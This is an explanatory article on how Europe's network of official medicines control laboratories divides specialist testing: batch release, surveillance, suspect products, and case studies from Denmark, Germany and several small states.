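# How Europe's national medicines control laboratories divide specialist testing among themselves

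## What medicines control laboratories do and how unequal they are

An Official Medicines Control Laboratory (OMCL), or control laboratory, is a public laboratory that tests medicines for the authorities, independently of the companies that make and sell them. Control laboratories in more than 40 countries, most of them European, belong to the General European OMCL Network (GEON), through which they share work, methods and results. The European Directorate for the Quality of Medicines & HealthCare (EDQM), a body of the Council of Europe in Strasbourg, acts as the network's secretariat. The laboratories differ greatly in what they can test, and none can test every product with every technique, so they divide the work.

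*Chargenprüfung als wesentliche Säule der Versorgung mit sicheren und wirksamen Impfstoffen* (Sediri-Schön, Lange and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a control laboratory as a public institution that carries out official tests on behalf of the competent authority, before or after a product goes on sale, and can show it has no conflict of interest. The tests cover finished medicines and related materials such as active ingredients, excipients and pools of blood plasma. The paper comes from the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, the German federal institute for vaccines and biomedicines, which is itself a control laboratory.

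National authorities set up and nominate the laboratories. A laboratory normally passes its findings to the medicines agency, the national authority that authorises and supervises medicines, and the agency decides what to do about them. Laboratories also serve ministries of health and agriculture, police and customs, according to the EDQM's brochure *The European Network of Official Medicines Control Laboratories (OMCLs)*. In some places, the laboratory and the authority are the same institution. In Germany, for example, the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut both tests vaccine batches and decides whether they may go on sale.

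A manufacturer tests its own product more fully than a control laboratory does. Sediri-Schön and colleagues explain that the manufacturer of a vaccine runs the long list of tests that the marketing authorisation prescribes for each batch, while the control laboratory repeats only a selection. For an mRNA vaccine against COVID-19, the selection is appearance, identity, potency and the integrity of the active substance. The repeat tests are valuable because a public laboratory has no financial reason to interpret a borderline result generously, whereas a company with a finished batch in the warehouse does. Testing can also show whether routine production still meets the specification that the company promised in its application, which the paper assessment of a new medicine cannot.

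### Three streams of work

Official Control Authority Batch Release (OCABR) applies to vaccines and to medicines made from human blood or plasma, with a similar procedure for veterinary vaccines. A control laboratory tests samples from the batch, reviews the manufacturer's production and control records and, if both are satisfactory, issues a certificate that other member states must recognise by law. According to the EDQM's annual report for 2023, *The European Network of Official Medicines Control Laboratories*, laboratories evaluated around 11,900 final batches that year and screened about 12,460 plasma pools, the mixed donations that companies make into blood products.

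Market surveillance testing checks samples of medicines already on sale against their authorised specifications. Laboratories and agencies choose the products mostly by risk. In the largest European programme, laboratories completed roughly 1,300 testing projects in 2023, and 3.4% of them (about 44) produced at least one result outside the specification. That share probably overstates the problem in the market as a whole, because laboratories focus on products they expect to have problems.

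Testing of suspect products starts with a seizure or a complaint. According to the EDQM, laboratories either compare a suspected fake with the genuine medicine or work out what is in an unknown product, such as a white powder confiscated by the police. In the 2000s, many laboratories moved capacity from planned surveillance to this work at the request of customs, police, food inspectors and courts. The network's members tested more than 5,000 suspected illegal and falsified medicines in the year reviewed at their June 2019 annual meeting, the EDQM reported in *OMCL Network discusses strategy and reviews past year's activity at annual meeting* (2019).

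These streams call for different skills. In batch release and surveillance, the analyst knows what the product should contain and usually has the manufacturer's method. An unknown powder has no specification or prescribed method, so the laboratory needs equipment and reference data broad enough to identify it. A laboratory can be very good at one of these kinds of testing and unable to do the other.

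Many laboratories have other duties, which the same staff carry out. They test medicines urgently after reports of adverse reactions, advise on applications for new medicines, check packaging and labelling, and help to develop methods and reference standards for the European Pharmacopoeia, the collection of legally binding quality standards for medicines. Some also test medical devices, cosmetics, food supplements or tattoo inks.

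### How the authorisation route affects who tests

A medicine can reach the market in an EU state by three routes, and the route strongly influences who tests it afterwards.

A company that applies successfully to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) through the centralised route receives one authorisation valid across the EU, and its medicine is then called a centrally authorised product. Each year the EMA's secretariat and scientific committees draw up a list of these products for testing, with final input from an advisory group of control laboratories. According to the EDQM, the 2023 list included 38 medicines for human use, six for veterinary use and one active ingredient.

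On the second route, several national agencies authorise a medicine based on one agency's assessment. The company uses the mutual recognition procedure if one state has already authorised the product, and the decentralised procedure if none has. Because the same medicine is then on sale in many countries, several laboratories could easily test it without knowing about each other's work. They therefore plan and report their tests through a common database, which held more than 17,800 records at the end of 2023.

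Under the national route, a medicine is authorised in a single state. Other states have little reason to test one their own patients cannot buy, so testing falls to the state that authorised it.

Batch release cuts across all of this. A vaccine or blood product may need an official certificate whichever way it came to be authorised.

### Why the laboratories formed a network

The European Commission and the Council of Europe decided on 26 May 1994 to set up a network of control laboratories, and the EDQM, as its technical secretariat, began to build it in 1995. Published accounts give either year as the founding date. Buchheit and Wanko (2014), in *The network of official medicines control laboratories*, write that the network was needed because single laboratories could not cope with the number and diversity of medicines. The EDQM emphasizes waste, since without coordination several countries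 would check the quality of identical products. Sharing results helps with both problems, because when one state accepts another's test, its own laboratory has time for a product that nobody has examined.

The number of laboratories has hardly changed since. Buchheit and Wanko counted 68 laboratories from 39 countries in 2014. The EDQM again counted 68, now from 42 countries, in *OMCL Network welcomes Türkiye as a full member*, after Türkiye gained that status in August 2024. Egypt's later entry as an associate member brought the total to 69 from 43 countries, according to the trade publisher GMP Publishing. Milne (2025) put the figure at almost 70 laboratories from over 40 countries in *EU OMCL network experience contributes to method implementation and reduced animal use*, a December 2025 presentation for the EDQM. There are more laboratories than countries because some countries have several.

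Membership does not give every laboratory access to the same work. The EDQM, in *OMCL – Background and mission*, distinguishes two levels of collaboration. All states that are members or observers of the European Pharmacopoeia Convention can take part in the general activities: the quality assurance programme, proficiency tests, general market surveillance studies, training and applied research. Laboratories from elsewhere can join as associate members. Three activities involve only countries of the EU and the European Economic Area (EEA), which adds Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, with Switzerland included where appropriate:

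- the testing of centrally authorised products;
- the surveillance of mutual recognition and decentralised products;
- batch release.

The restriction follows from the law, because these programmes serve authorisations and certificates that have effect under EU rules, and a laboratory outside those rules cannot produce a result that binds a member state. Milne notes that participation by EU and EEA laboratories also depends on their individual competencies, so each restricted group contains only a subset of the network.

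### How far the laboratories differ

The Paul-Ehrlich-Institut is one of the larger laboratories. German law requires it to release every batch of vaccine before sale in Germany, and it also tests allergen preparations, as *Allergen-specific immunotherapy and evidence* describes. During the pandemic it tested mRNA and adenovirus vaccines for the European market. It released the first batches on 23 December 2020, two days after the first COVID-19 vaccine was authorised, because it had already set up and validated the tests. It ran its laboratories in shifts so that one infection would not stop all testing, and it continued to release measles and influenza vaccines. It also carried out tests for World Health Organization certification.

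Even so, a large laboratory can cover as narrow a range of products as a small one. The institute's remit is vaccines and biomedicines, and it excludes the ordinary tablets that make up much of what other control laboratories handle.

Participation in the network's programmes shows roughly how much the laboratories differ. The counts below come from the EDQM's annual report for 2023, except for the total membership, which the EDQM gave in August 2024.

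| Activity | Laboratories taking part | Period | Open to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership of the network | 68 | August 2024 | All members |
| Contributing to the database on mutual recognition and decentralised products | 37 | 2007 to 2023 | EU/EEA |
| Identifying the substance in a "blind" sample | 29 | 2023 | All members |
| Issuing test reports on mutual recognition and decentralised products | 28 | 2023 | EU/EEA |
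| Study of illegal products sold to improve sports performance | 14 | Completed 2023 | All members |
| Working group on gene therapy products | 11 | 2023 | All members |
| Sharing data on veterinary market surveillance through common templates | 6 | 2023 | EU/EEA |

The figure of 28 out of 68 exaggerates the gap, because laboratories outside the EU and EEA could not have joined the restricted programmes. Participation also depends on choice as well as ability, since a laboratory that could have identified the blind sample may have been busy with other work that month. The gene therapy group, which has only 11 laboratories, is probably the best guide to real scarcity. Gene therapies often use a harmless virus to carry genetic material into the patient's cells, and to test them a laboratory must, among other things, measure how many copies of the viral genome a dose contains. The group has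 been validating standard methods for this.

EU law allows such differences. Under Article 114 of Directive 2001/83/EC, the main EU law on medicines for human use, a member state may require official testing of a vaccine batch but does not have to, so it can decide not to build that capacity at all. Milne lists specialised centres, work sharing and the mutual recognition of results as critical to the network's success.

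### What lets one laboratory accept another's result

The network gives states three reasons to trust the foreign laboratories they rely on. The laboratories run their quality systems according to ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing laboratories, which covers areas including staff training, calibration, records and reporting. In a peer audit, specialists from other control laboratories check whether a laboratory meets that standard and the network's own guidelines. In a proficiency test, many laboratories analyse samples of the same material, and the organiser compares their results.

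Buchheit and Wanko treat the audits as the basis for the mutual recognition of test results. The EDQM counted 239 full joint audits from the start of the programme in 1997 to the end of 2023. Fifteen of the audits in 2023 were full reassessments, and at that pace a complete round of the network would take between four and five years. Laboratories also take proficiency tests between audits. The EDQM organised ten of these studies in 2023, five physico-chemical and five biological.

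These checks show that a laboratory works well in general, but not that its staff can run a particular manufacturer's potency test on a particular vaccine. To show this, the laboratory needs a method transfer, in which it sets up the manufacturer's validated test and shows that the test works on its own premises. Milne states explicitly that the laboratory verifies its own use of the method and does not validate the method again. A method transfer still requires reagents, training and months of work, even when the network has audited the laboratory.

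### The revised EU legislation

The European Parliament adopted a new directive and a new regulation on medicines on 25 November 2026. *EU Pharma Package Approved* (2026), by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, notes that the new directive replaces Directive 2001/83/EC. The old directive provides the present legal basis for the batch release of human vaccines and blood products. A separate law, Regulation 2019/6, covers veterinary batch release.

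The new legislation enters into force on 23 December 2026 and mostly applies from December 2028, according to Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica*. Some measures apply earlier, including vouchers for new antimicrobials, regulatory sandboxes and measures against shortages. Article 114 should therefore remain the basis for batch release for about two more years, and any change the new directive makes to the laboratories' position would take effect only after that. The directive's compromise text (Council of the European Union, 2026) requires experts involved in the surveillance of medicines to have no interests in the pharmaceutical industry that could affect their impartiality, and to declare their financial interests every year.

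The reform may affect the laboratories sooner by shortening the time they have to prepare their tests. They prepare during the scientific assessment of a new medicine, which the reform cuts from 210 to 180 days. In *Independent control of COVID-19 vaccines by EU Official Control Authority Batch Release*, Milne and colleagues (2023) say a normal method transfer takes between a year and 18 months. They think laboratories can still release batches on time because the assessment, including pauses for questions to the company, takes at least a year in practice. The 30-day cut is small by comparison, provided that the manufacturer contacts a laboratory before applying for authorisation, as they recommend.

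## Finding out which laboratory can test what

A manufacturer that wants to contact a control laboratory early must first find out which laboratory could run the tests, and so must a medicines agency that wants another state to test for it. Dividing the work therefore starts with an inventory of the products each laboratory can test, the techniques it can run and the people who can interpret the results.

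Milne explains that for vaccines and blood products, the network itself uses its databases and contacts between members to find laboratories with "potential competence", and then gives the manufacturer a contact list. Their competence is only potential at this stage because a laboratory doesn't prove that it can test a particular product until it completes the method transfer.

A laboratory can also assess its own capabilities. The Danish Medicines Agency's *Annual OMCL Report 2021* (2022) describes a gap analysis in which the Danish control laboratory examined its ability to test vaccines. It decided to seek collaboration on batch release tests with the laboratories that already ran them, and to concentrate on general tests that apply to many injectable products: impurities, bacterial toxins, other fever-causing substances and particles too small to see. In 2022 it began using a particle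 counter for the last of these.

### Product classes, techniques and expertise

Laboratories specialise by product class, by technique or by expertise, and the help a state needs depends on which of these it lacks. A state that cannot test a product class may have to send the whole job abroad. A state that lacks a technique may have to send only one or two tests, and one that lacks expertise may have to ask someone to read a document.

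Product classes include vaccines, plasma products, veterinary vaccines, radiopharmaceuticals and gene therapies. Each needs its own tests, materials and premises, so laboratories cannot quickly copy one another's specialisms. To test a vaccine, a laboratory depends on the manufacturer for written procedures, critical reagents and reference material, so funding alone is not enough to set up testing. For plasma products, a laboratory must screen large numbers of donation pools for viruses. Potency tests for veterinary vaccines have traditionally required animals, but the EDQM reports that several laboratories have introduced an animal-free test for inactivated rabies vaccine, which should make this testing easier for other laboratories to take up.

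Testing radiopharmaceuticals adds a legal barrier. In Denmark, anyone who works with open radioactive sources must get authorisation from the radiation protection authority before starting, and needs an approved coordinator and approved premises, according to *Radioactive substances*, guidance from the Technical University of Denmark. The university also recommends keeping the number of such laboratories small.

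High-resolution mass spectrometry can be used on many product classes, but a laboratory needs more than the instrument. The technique measures the mass of a molecule precisely enough to help identify an unknown substance. The Danish Medicines Agency's *Annual OMCL Report 2025* (2026) describes its use in screening for semaglutide and similar drugs. Analysts compare a sample with a library they built from reference standards, looking for at least three charged forms of the molecule, each with a mass within ten parts per million of the expected value. Another laboratory with the same instrument would still have to build the library, because analysts can report only a substance's most likely identity if the library has no reference for it.

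The Danish work on nitrosamines shows how long this can take. Nitrosamines are possible carcinogens that turned up in some blood pressure medicines in 2018. According to the Danish Medicines Agency's *Annual OMCL Report 2019-2020* (2021), the Danish laboratory first tried to measure twelve of them by gas chromatography with mass spectrometry but found the instrument unsuitable for such low levels. It switched to liquid chromatography. By the end of 2023 it had validated a method for two nitrosamines in one family of medicines and was still considering a more sensitive instrument. An inventory could have correctly listed "mass spectrometry" for the laboratory in 2019, but the entry would not have helped anyone who needed a medicine tested for nitrosamines.

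Cell-based assays are also hard to copy, because they measure what a biological medicine does to living cells, and cells respond differently from one day to the next. The Danish laboratory, for example, tests adalimumab, an antibody that blocks the inflammatory protein TNF-alpha, by measuring how well it neutralises that protein. A laboratory running such an assay has to keep the cells healthy, train its analysts and test a reference preparation alongside every sample. The network offers training in cell-based assays, and a laboratory can send staff to watch an assay at a laboratory that already runs it.

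Laboratories can also divide a single project by technique. In a study of tadalafil, a drug for erectile dysfunction, several laboratories tried to tell manufacturers apart by the chemical traces in each one's active ingredient. According to the Danish Medicines Agency's *Annual OMCL Report 2022 and 2023* (2024), the Danish laboratory measured ten residual solvents in 46 samples, while others used techniques such as nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) and liquid chromatography. By combining the data on impurities, solvents and NMR, the laboratories could distinguish all 13 manufacturers. A laboratory without NMR may therefore need to find a partner that has it to trace a suspicious sample.

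### Expertise as a separate specialism

Some competence, such as the ability to develop new test methods, is not tied to any instrument, and a laboratory that runs an existing test well may have nobody who could design one. The Danish laboratory developed an antibody-based test for allergen products, using World Health Organization allergen standards, because the complexity of the finished products had long made them difficult to standardise.

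Laboratories also need expertise in statistics, especially for cell-based assays and other biological tests. The analyst often plots the response against the logarithm of the dose, for the sample and for a reference. If both give straight lines with the same slope *b*, and intercepts *a*ₛ (sample) and *a*ᵣ (reference), the relative potency ρ follows from log ρ = (*a*ₛ − *a*ᵣ)/*b*. If the slopes differ, the calculated potency depends on the dose, so no single value exists. CombiStats, a program from the EDQM, does these calculations, and 960 licences were issued for it in 2023. Using the same software makes results comparable between laboratories, but an analyst still has to recognise when a curve does not fit the model.

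Laboratories find many problems by reviewing dossiers, the technical files that companies submit to the authorities. In Denmark in 2023, 69% of the problems found in laboratory controls concerned labelling, 27% concerned documentation and only 4% came from laboratory analysis. A case from 2025 shows why it helps to combine document review with laboratory testing. Danish analysts found that a reference standard would not dissolve fully in the amount of solvent that the authorised method prescribed. The company had therefore validated its method with a saturated solution, which made the validation wrong. The company's quality control laboratory had already begun to use more solvent, without getting approval for the change or validating it. The product met its specification, so a laboratory that checked only the final test result would have missed these problems.

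Expertise is hard to copy because only a few experienced people have it, but a laboratory can get help from another and then learn to do the testing itself. In 2021 the Danish laboratory needed help from the Swedish one to screen a cream for undeclared corticosteroids. By the end of 2023 the Danish laboratory had validated its own method for steroids in creams.

### Radiopharmaceuticals in Denmark

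Radiopharmaceuticals are medicines that contain a radioactive substance, and doctors use many of them for scans. Hospitals often prepare them on site by drawing technetium-99m from a generator and adding it to a kit containing the other ingredients. The Danish laboratory tested these kits, the generators and some ready-made products. It measured radiochemical purity, the share of the radioactivity that is in the intended chemical form, and radionuclide purity, the share that comes from the intended isotope. It also checked whether the preparation procedure in the company's own testing matched the instructions given to hospitals.

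The Danish Medicines Agency's *Annual OMCL Report 2024* (2025) reports 39 laboratory staff, of whom three chemists and two technicians tested radiopharmaceuticals. It calls the laboratory the only one in the network with the facilities and competence for this work. This is the laboratory's own claim, but the German cases below partly support it.

One difficulty was the short time available for testing. In 2019 the laboratory tested DaTSCAN, an injection of radioactive iodine that helps doctors distinguish Parkinson's disease from essential tremor. The sample arrived in the morning and expired at 19:00 the same day, so the team had to finish all tests of radioactivity and radiochemical purity within a few hours. Shortages of the antibody product Zevalin, and later of its active substance, also led the laboratory to postpone testing the product from 2020 to 2021 and then to 2023.

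The team received requests when hospitals complained about products, other control laboratories asked for tests, or revisions of the European Pharmacopoeia required new checks. The laboratory also chose products itself, favouring those it had not tested before. The Danish Medicines Agency's *Annual Report of activities concerning the OMCL-cooperation 2018* describes two ways of cooperating: another laboratory sent its batches to Denmark, or the Danish laboratory tested batches from its own market and sent the other laboratory the reports.

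The Danish team and a German control laboratory, the LLBB, divided the tests on individual products between them. For some kits licensed in Germany, the Danish team performed only the methods that involved radioactivity. The LLBB could therefore keep the rest of the testing even though it lacked the facilities for those methods.

The Danish laboratory shared its results through the network's database for mutual recognition and decentralised products. It uploaded all its radiopharmaceutical reports to a separate folder there, including those for centrally and nationally authorised products, so other laboratories could find them.

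A laboratory with no equivalent elsewhere has trouble proving that it does its work well. In 2018 the EDQM's proficiency tests did not meet the requirement for radiopharmaceuticals, and the Danish laboratory relied on the national radiation protection institute to verify the calibration of some equipment. The Danish laboratory also began to work with a Chinese state laboratory, partly to compare results. In 2020 and 2021 it joined an exercise run by the National Physical Laboratory in the United Kingdom, which used environmental samples containing cobalt-60, barium-133 and europium-154. Its z-scores were 1.0 or below. A z-score is the distance between a laboratory's result and the accepted value, divided by a standard deviation set for the exercise, and laboratories usually treat anything up to 2 as satisfactory. The scores are good evidence that the team measured radioactivity correctly,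 but weaker evidence that it can measure radiochemical purity accurately, which also depends on separating the different chemical forms in a medicine.

The only difficulty listed in the 2024 report is the closure of the laboratory's analytical testing of radiopharmaceuticals. The Danish government had decided to cut 1,000 full-time state posts in 2025, and the laboratory stopped this testing on 1 January of that year. Preparing for the closure took up much of 2024. In the previous three years, 15% of the team's controls found a result outside the specification and 46% found errors in the documentation. The agency does not give the number of controls, and the team chose products partly for their risk, so these rates do not describe the whole market, but they do suggest that the tests were finding real problems.

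The following year's report lists 34 employees and no radiopharmaceutical team. It no longer includes radiochemistry among the types of testing or radiopharmaceuticals in the laboratory's field of activity. Staff can still check documents and labels and join inspections of manufacturers. The report for 2025 has "Nothing to report" under difficulties. The agency names no laboratory that has taken over the radioactive tests, although other states had relied on its laboratory as the only specialist.

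### Eleven laboratories and a gene therapy assay

Several laboratories have tried to jointly build competence in gene therapy testing before any one of them becomes the established specialist. The 11 laboratories of the gene therapy working group are preparing the network to monitor these products, according to the EDQM's *OMCL Gene Therapy Working Group study published*. They have also written a white paper on the challenges of testing them. The group's main published result is the joint validation of an assay for viral genome titre, the concentration of viral genomes in a preparation.

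The assay is for gene therapies carried by adeno-associated virus (AAV), which doctors dose by the number of viral genomes. The working group used quantitative PCR, which copies a chosen stretch of DNA in repeated cycles. Analysts count the cycles it takes for the signal to cross a threshold and compare that number with a standard curve made from samples of known concentration. Under ideal conditions the DNA doubles in each cycle, so an error of one cycle makes the estimated dose wrong by a factor of two.

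The laboratories chose to copy a DNA sequence called ITR2, which lies at the ends of the genome in a wide range of AAV products. Products with different therapeutic genes and outer shells share this sequence, so one assay can be used for many of them. If the laboratories had chosen the therapeutic gene, they would have needed a new assay for every product.

The drawback of ITR2 is that its DNA folds into a hairpin that the copying enzyme cannot easily enter. The group made its standard curve from a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, containing the sequence. Analysts cut the plasmid outside the ITR regions before the assay, which helped the hairpin open.

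The study covered five AAV preparations, including two public reference stocks. The Danish Medicines Agency, whose laboratory took part, reprints the abstract in its report for 2022 and 2023. The group found the accuracy and precision satisfactory, and judged the agreement between laboratories acceptable compared with similar studies. That is a modest standard, since results from this kind of assay usually vary considerably between laboratories. The group also considered running a reference stock in every assay promising, because this can reveal where a laboratory's results drift and reduce the differences between laboratories.

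A laboratory can belong to the group without being able to release or monitor a gene therapy. The genome titre gives the dose but does not show whether the virus enters cells or whether the gene works once inside. An inventory should therefore record, separately from membership, which of the 11 laboratories can run this assay.

### Germany and Poland

Germany divides laboratory work by product class. The Paul-Ehrlich-Institut tests vaccines and biomedicines at federal level, while laboratories such as the LLBB, which serves the states of Berlin and Brandenburg, test chemical medicines. A foreign agency that asks whether "Germany" can test a product may therefore get a misleading answer. The kits shared with Denmark also show that a country with several laboratories cannot necessarily run every test.

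Poland's separate veterinary institute, the National Veterinary Research Institute, is an example of how little an outsider can learn from public information. The EDQM lists Poland, with Belgium, Germany and Slovakia, as represented in the advisory group elected in 2023 for the network that releases batches of veterinary vaccines. This shows that Poland helps run the network, but not which vaccines the institute can test or how often it tests them. Even taking part in veterinary batch release is little evidence of laboratory capacity, because the programme includes both official testing, for products on a restricted list, and a review of the manufacturer's batch records.

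### Records of competence and their faults

The most formal record is the scope of accreditation, the list of methods or techniques for which an outside body has found a laboratory competent. The Danish laboratory's scope refers to a list of methods, mainly from the European Pharmacopoeia, and to techniques approved by the accreditation body. Since 2006 part of the scope has been flexible, which normally allows a laboratory to add or change methods within an approved technique without a new assessment each time. Outsiders therefore need the laboratory's current list of methods, as well as its certificate, to see what it can test.

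Network databases record work already done, so they are better evidence of what a laboratory does than of what it could do. A laboratory may be able to test a product that nobody has asked it to. A contact list gives the enquirer someone to ask. Questionnaires, such as one a laboratory might complete when it joins a network, can cover staff and equipment not recorded elsewhere, but they rely on what the laboratory reported about itself on a single date.

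All these records go out of date. In its 2024 report, published in June 2025, the Danish agency still described its laboratory as the only one able to test radiopharmaceuticals, although the testing had stopped five months earlier. The closure appears only in the report's last section. In its 2025 report, published in August 2026, the agency described an accreditation renewal in January 2026 as still to come.

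A laboratory may also have a technique and not use it when it would help. In 2020 the EDQM sent laboratories an unknown sample that contained agmatine sulphate, a highly polar substance. The Danish laboratory used its usual methods for unknown products and misidentified the substance, while some other laboratories identified it correctly with Raman spectroscopy or NMR. The Danish laboratory appears to have had access to Raman, since it reported Raman measurements on sildenafil samples in the same two-year period. Someone relying on a list of its equipment would therefore have expected it to be able to identify the sample.

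Other techniques fall out of regular use. The table, based on the Danish Medicines Agency's annual reports, shows how many suspected illegal products the Danish laboratory tested each year. According to the reports, the laboratory has mainly used high-resolution mass spectrometry for these tests in recent years.

| Year | Employees | Suspected illegal samples tested | Tested radiopharmaceuticals |
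|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 31 | 30 | Yes |
| 2019 | 30 | 13 | Yes |
| 2020 | 31 | 8 | Yes |
| 2021 | 39 | 9 | Yes |
| 2022 | 36 | 3 | Yes |
| 2023 | 39 | 9 | Yes |
| 2024 | 39 | 6 | Yes |
| 2025 | 34 | 6 | No |

Staff numbers are almost no guide to what a laboratory can test. The laboratory had more employees in 2025 than in 2018, but it tested only a fifth as many suspected illegal products and no radiopharmaceuticals. The low sample numbers do not prove that its analysts lost the skill, because they also used mass spectrometry for other work, including a screen of 24 food supplements in 2025. They correctly identified the unknown samples in the EDQM's exercises in 2024 and 2025. The laboratory also plans some work partly for practice. For example, one aim of a project on suppositories and vaginal tablets was to maintain its technicians' experience with a particular test.

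A laboratory's dependence on one person is harder to see from outside. The Danish agency's 2018 report listed six expert groups of the European Pharmacopoeia. The agency had one named employee in each of four, covering organic chemistry, radiopharmaceuticals, human vaccines and veterinary vaccines, and its seats in the other two were vacant. That year the laboratory left two posts unfilled, two employees took voluntary retirement and two reduced their hours. By 2024 the agency's list had lost both vaccine groups and gained groups on cell therapies and monoclonal antibodies. A seat in an expert group is only an indirect sign of what a laboratory can test, but the change shows how quickly a small institution's expertise can shift.

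A more useful entry would show when the laboratory last ran the method on a real sample, its latest proficiency result, how many analysts can perform the test without help, and whether the laboratory still has the reagents. Most of this information changes every year, so somebody has to ask for it annually.

### Planned and inherited specialisms

The gene therapy group was clearly planned, since the laboratories formed it to prepare for a class of products that few of them could test. The Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's role is also deliberate, at least in its present form, because it is based on German law.

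The origin of the Danish specialism is less clear. The agency calls its former radiopharmaceutical team a "Center of Excellence" and has described findings going back to 2010, but it does not explain in its reports from 2018 onwards why the work came to be done in Denmark. Local industry may have helped. DTU Health Tech's *Radiopharmaceuticals* describes a Danish university laboratory that makes radioactive drugs and sells them to hospitals at home and abroad. But neither institution has published anything linking this production to the agency's specialism, and a local market is not enough to create a specialist, since Germany licensed kits of its own and still needed Denmark for the radioactive tests.

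The EDQM's account gives no history for Poland. The veterinary institute may have its role because of a state decision, the country's livestock industry or expertise it already had, but nothing in the public record supports one explanation over the others.

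## Deciding what a small laboratory keeps and what it leaves to others

A small state's medicines agency rarely plans its laboratory from scratch. It has instruments and staff from earlier decisions, and each year it must keep paying for them or give some up. It can decide one test at a time, because a laboratory may have good reasons to measure the content of a tablet itself but send a vaccine abroad for testing.

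### What to ask about each test

A small state may sample very few medicines each year. Malta, which has a little over half a million people, chose four products for its national surveillance plan in 2023 and sampled two more for the European plan, according to the Malta Medicines Authority's *Annual Report 2023*. By comparison, the Danish Medicines Agency, which has a medium-sized laboratory, called in 229 finished products in 2025, though it checked some only on paper. If Malta's six products each needed a different method, a Maltese laboratory would use each method for only one product a year.

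A laboratory pays the fixed costs of a test, such as the instrument, its maintenance, the analyst's salary, reference standards and accreditation, whether or not any samples arrive. Harris, Ndmondo-Sigonda and colleagues (2023) note in *Innovation in laboratory testing approaches to oversee Africa's local production of medical products* that costs are highest in the early stages of building capacity, but that maintenance and training need secure funding long afterwards. A laboratory deciding whether to keep a technique it already runs should therefore count only future spending, not what it paid for the instrument.

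Analysts need practice to stay competent. In a 2025 comparison exercise on particulate contamination, the Danish biological laboratory's first result was unacceptable, and it obtained an acceptable one while following up the error. A laboratory that tests only two real samples a year would have few other chances to discover such a problem. Proficiency tests and studies of reference standards can give its analysts more practice, but they also take up the analysts' time.

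Some urgent tests are simple. In 2025, Danish healthcare workers complained that certain glass ampoules crumbled when they opened them, and one person was cut. The laboratory opened some ampoules, had the same trouble and advised the company to tell users how to open them. An agency without a laboratory could have done much of this, but it would have needed outside help if the complaint had concerned an impurity.

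An agency has more reason to keep a test in its own laboratory if the samples spoil quickly or if customs may delay them. Tablets are usually easy to ship, but live viruses need cold transport and controlled drugs need import and export permits. The radioactive injection that the Danish team tested in 2019 expired on the evening it arrived.

Finally, the agency needs to find out whether another laboratory will take the work. That laboratory may have the right instrument but no free analyst, or it may lack the manufacturer's reagents. The agency should get a written commitment before it gives up its own test, since restarting a test takes much longer than stopping it.

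### What four small states have kept

Cyprus spreads the cost of its State General Laboratory over several public duties. According to the laboratory's *Annual Report 2018*, it took part that year in European networks on pesticide residues, veterinary drug residues and materials that touch food. It also belonged to the networks of customs laboratories, forensic institutes and medicines control laboratories. Its customs work covered new psychoactive substances, and its forensic work covered drugs, arson, gunshot residues and explosives.

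A mass spectrometer that detects pesticides can also detect an undeclared drug in a food supplement. The Cypriot laboratory can therefore collect samples for an expensive technique from several authorities at home, whereas a laboratory that tests only medicines would have to find them abroad. But the laboratory has to validate separate methods for detecting a trace of pesticide in honey and for checking whether a tablet contains its declared dose. A food scare may also occupy the instrument when the medicines agency needs it. Membership of all these networks shows how broad the laboratory's duties are, but not how many medicines it tests.

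Latvia has kept a small set of ordinary techniques. The EDQM's *OMCL Network Quality Management System Attestation* (2023) lists five test methods that auditors assessed at the Latvian laboratory in September 2022:

- measurement of pH;
- absorption of ultraviolet and visible light;
- liquid chromatography with a diode array detector, which separates the substances in a sample and records the light each one absorbs;
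- dissolution of tablets or capsules in a rotating basket;
- dissolution of tablets or capsules in a vessel with a rotating paddle.

With these methods a laboratory can check whether an ordinary tablet contains the right substance, how much it contains, and how quickly the tablet releases it. Those checks cover much of what matters in a tablet, but the methods are of little use for a vaccine or an antibody. The laboratory may be able to do more than the list suggests, because auditors assess selected methods and part of its accreditation is flexible. The attestation was valid until 2 October 2026.

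The laboratory also does work that would be awkward to send abroad, such as testing the purified water that pharmacies produce and preparing standardised solutions and reagents for them on request. Latvia's State Agency of Medicines, in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), adds that the laboratory kept its accreditation, passed proficiency tests and carried out three qualifications of EDQM reference standards that it had never done before.

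Estonia's State Agency of Medicines also has its own laboratory. Its *Quality control of medicines* (2023) describes tests on authorised and unauthorised medicines, pharmacy-prepared products, active ingredients and excipients. The agency treats membership of the network as a way to have these results recognised internationally. The laboratory can therefore contribute results to other states as well as use theirs.

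Malta had no control laboratory in 2023. Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency arranged for a control laboratory to test Maltese samples. Meanwhile, the Malta Medicines Authority was studying whether to set up its own laboratory. The Authority gave no cost estimate and said only that the study would consider innovation and best practices "within a sustainable framework".

### Four ways to get a test done

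An agency that keeps a test pays the fixed cost from taxes or fees. In return, it decides what to test first and receives the result without negotiating for it. The Latvian agency gets most of its money from fees for its services, so companies indirectly help pay for its laboratory.

A small laboratory can also contract the test to another control laboratory, as Malta does with the UK's MHRA. British laboratories are excluded from the network's programmes for EU and EEA states only, but this need not stop Malta from using their results in its national surveillance, because its own authority decides how to act on them.

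Malta has published the terms of a similar arrangement for food. Under the Department of Contracts' *Contract Agreement* (2024), the Czech State Veterinary Institute in Jihlava tests samples for residues and contaminants on behalf of Malta's National Veterinary Laboratory. Malta pays up to €1,320,375 over three years, excluding VAT. This maximum includes confirmatory tests and extra samples for follow-up investigations, so a suspicious finding does not require a new contract. Malta may end the contract if the institute performs badly.

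The institute must be available by telephone during business hours, Monday to Friday, which is enough for planned monitoring. An agency that wanted urgent tests of suspect medicines would need to negotiate weekend access and a maximum reporting time. A contract for medicines should also state whether the laboratory may share results with other states and who may see the manufacturer's confidential method.

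Some control laboratories test medicines for one another. In 2025 the Danish Medicines Agency sent six medicines to other control laboratories under the mutual agreement for products that several national agencies have authorised. Such exchanges are easier for a laboratory that can offer a useful test in return.

Mutual recognition of test results is one of the network's main goals. A state that relies on another state's existing result pays no laboratory fee, but it has no say in which product or batch is tested. It also has to check that the result applies to its own market, because a certificate covers only the tested batch, which may have come from a different factory or spent less time in storage than the batches sold there.

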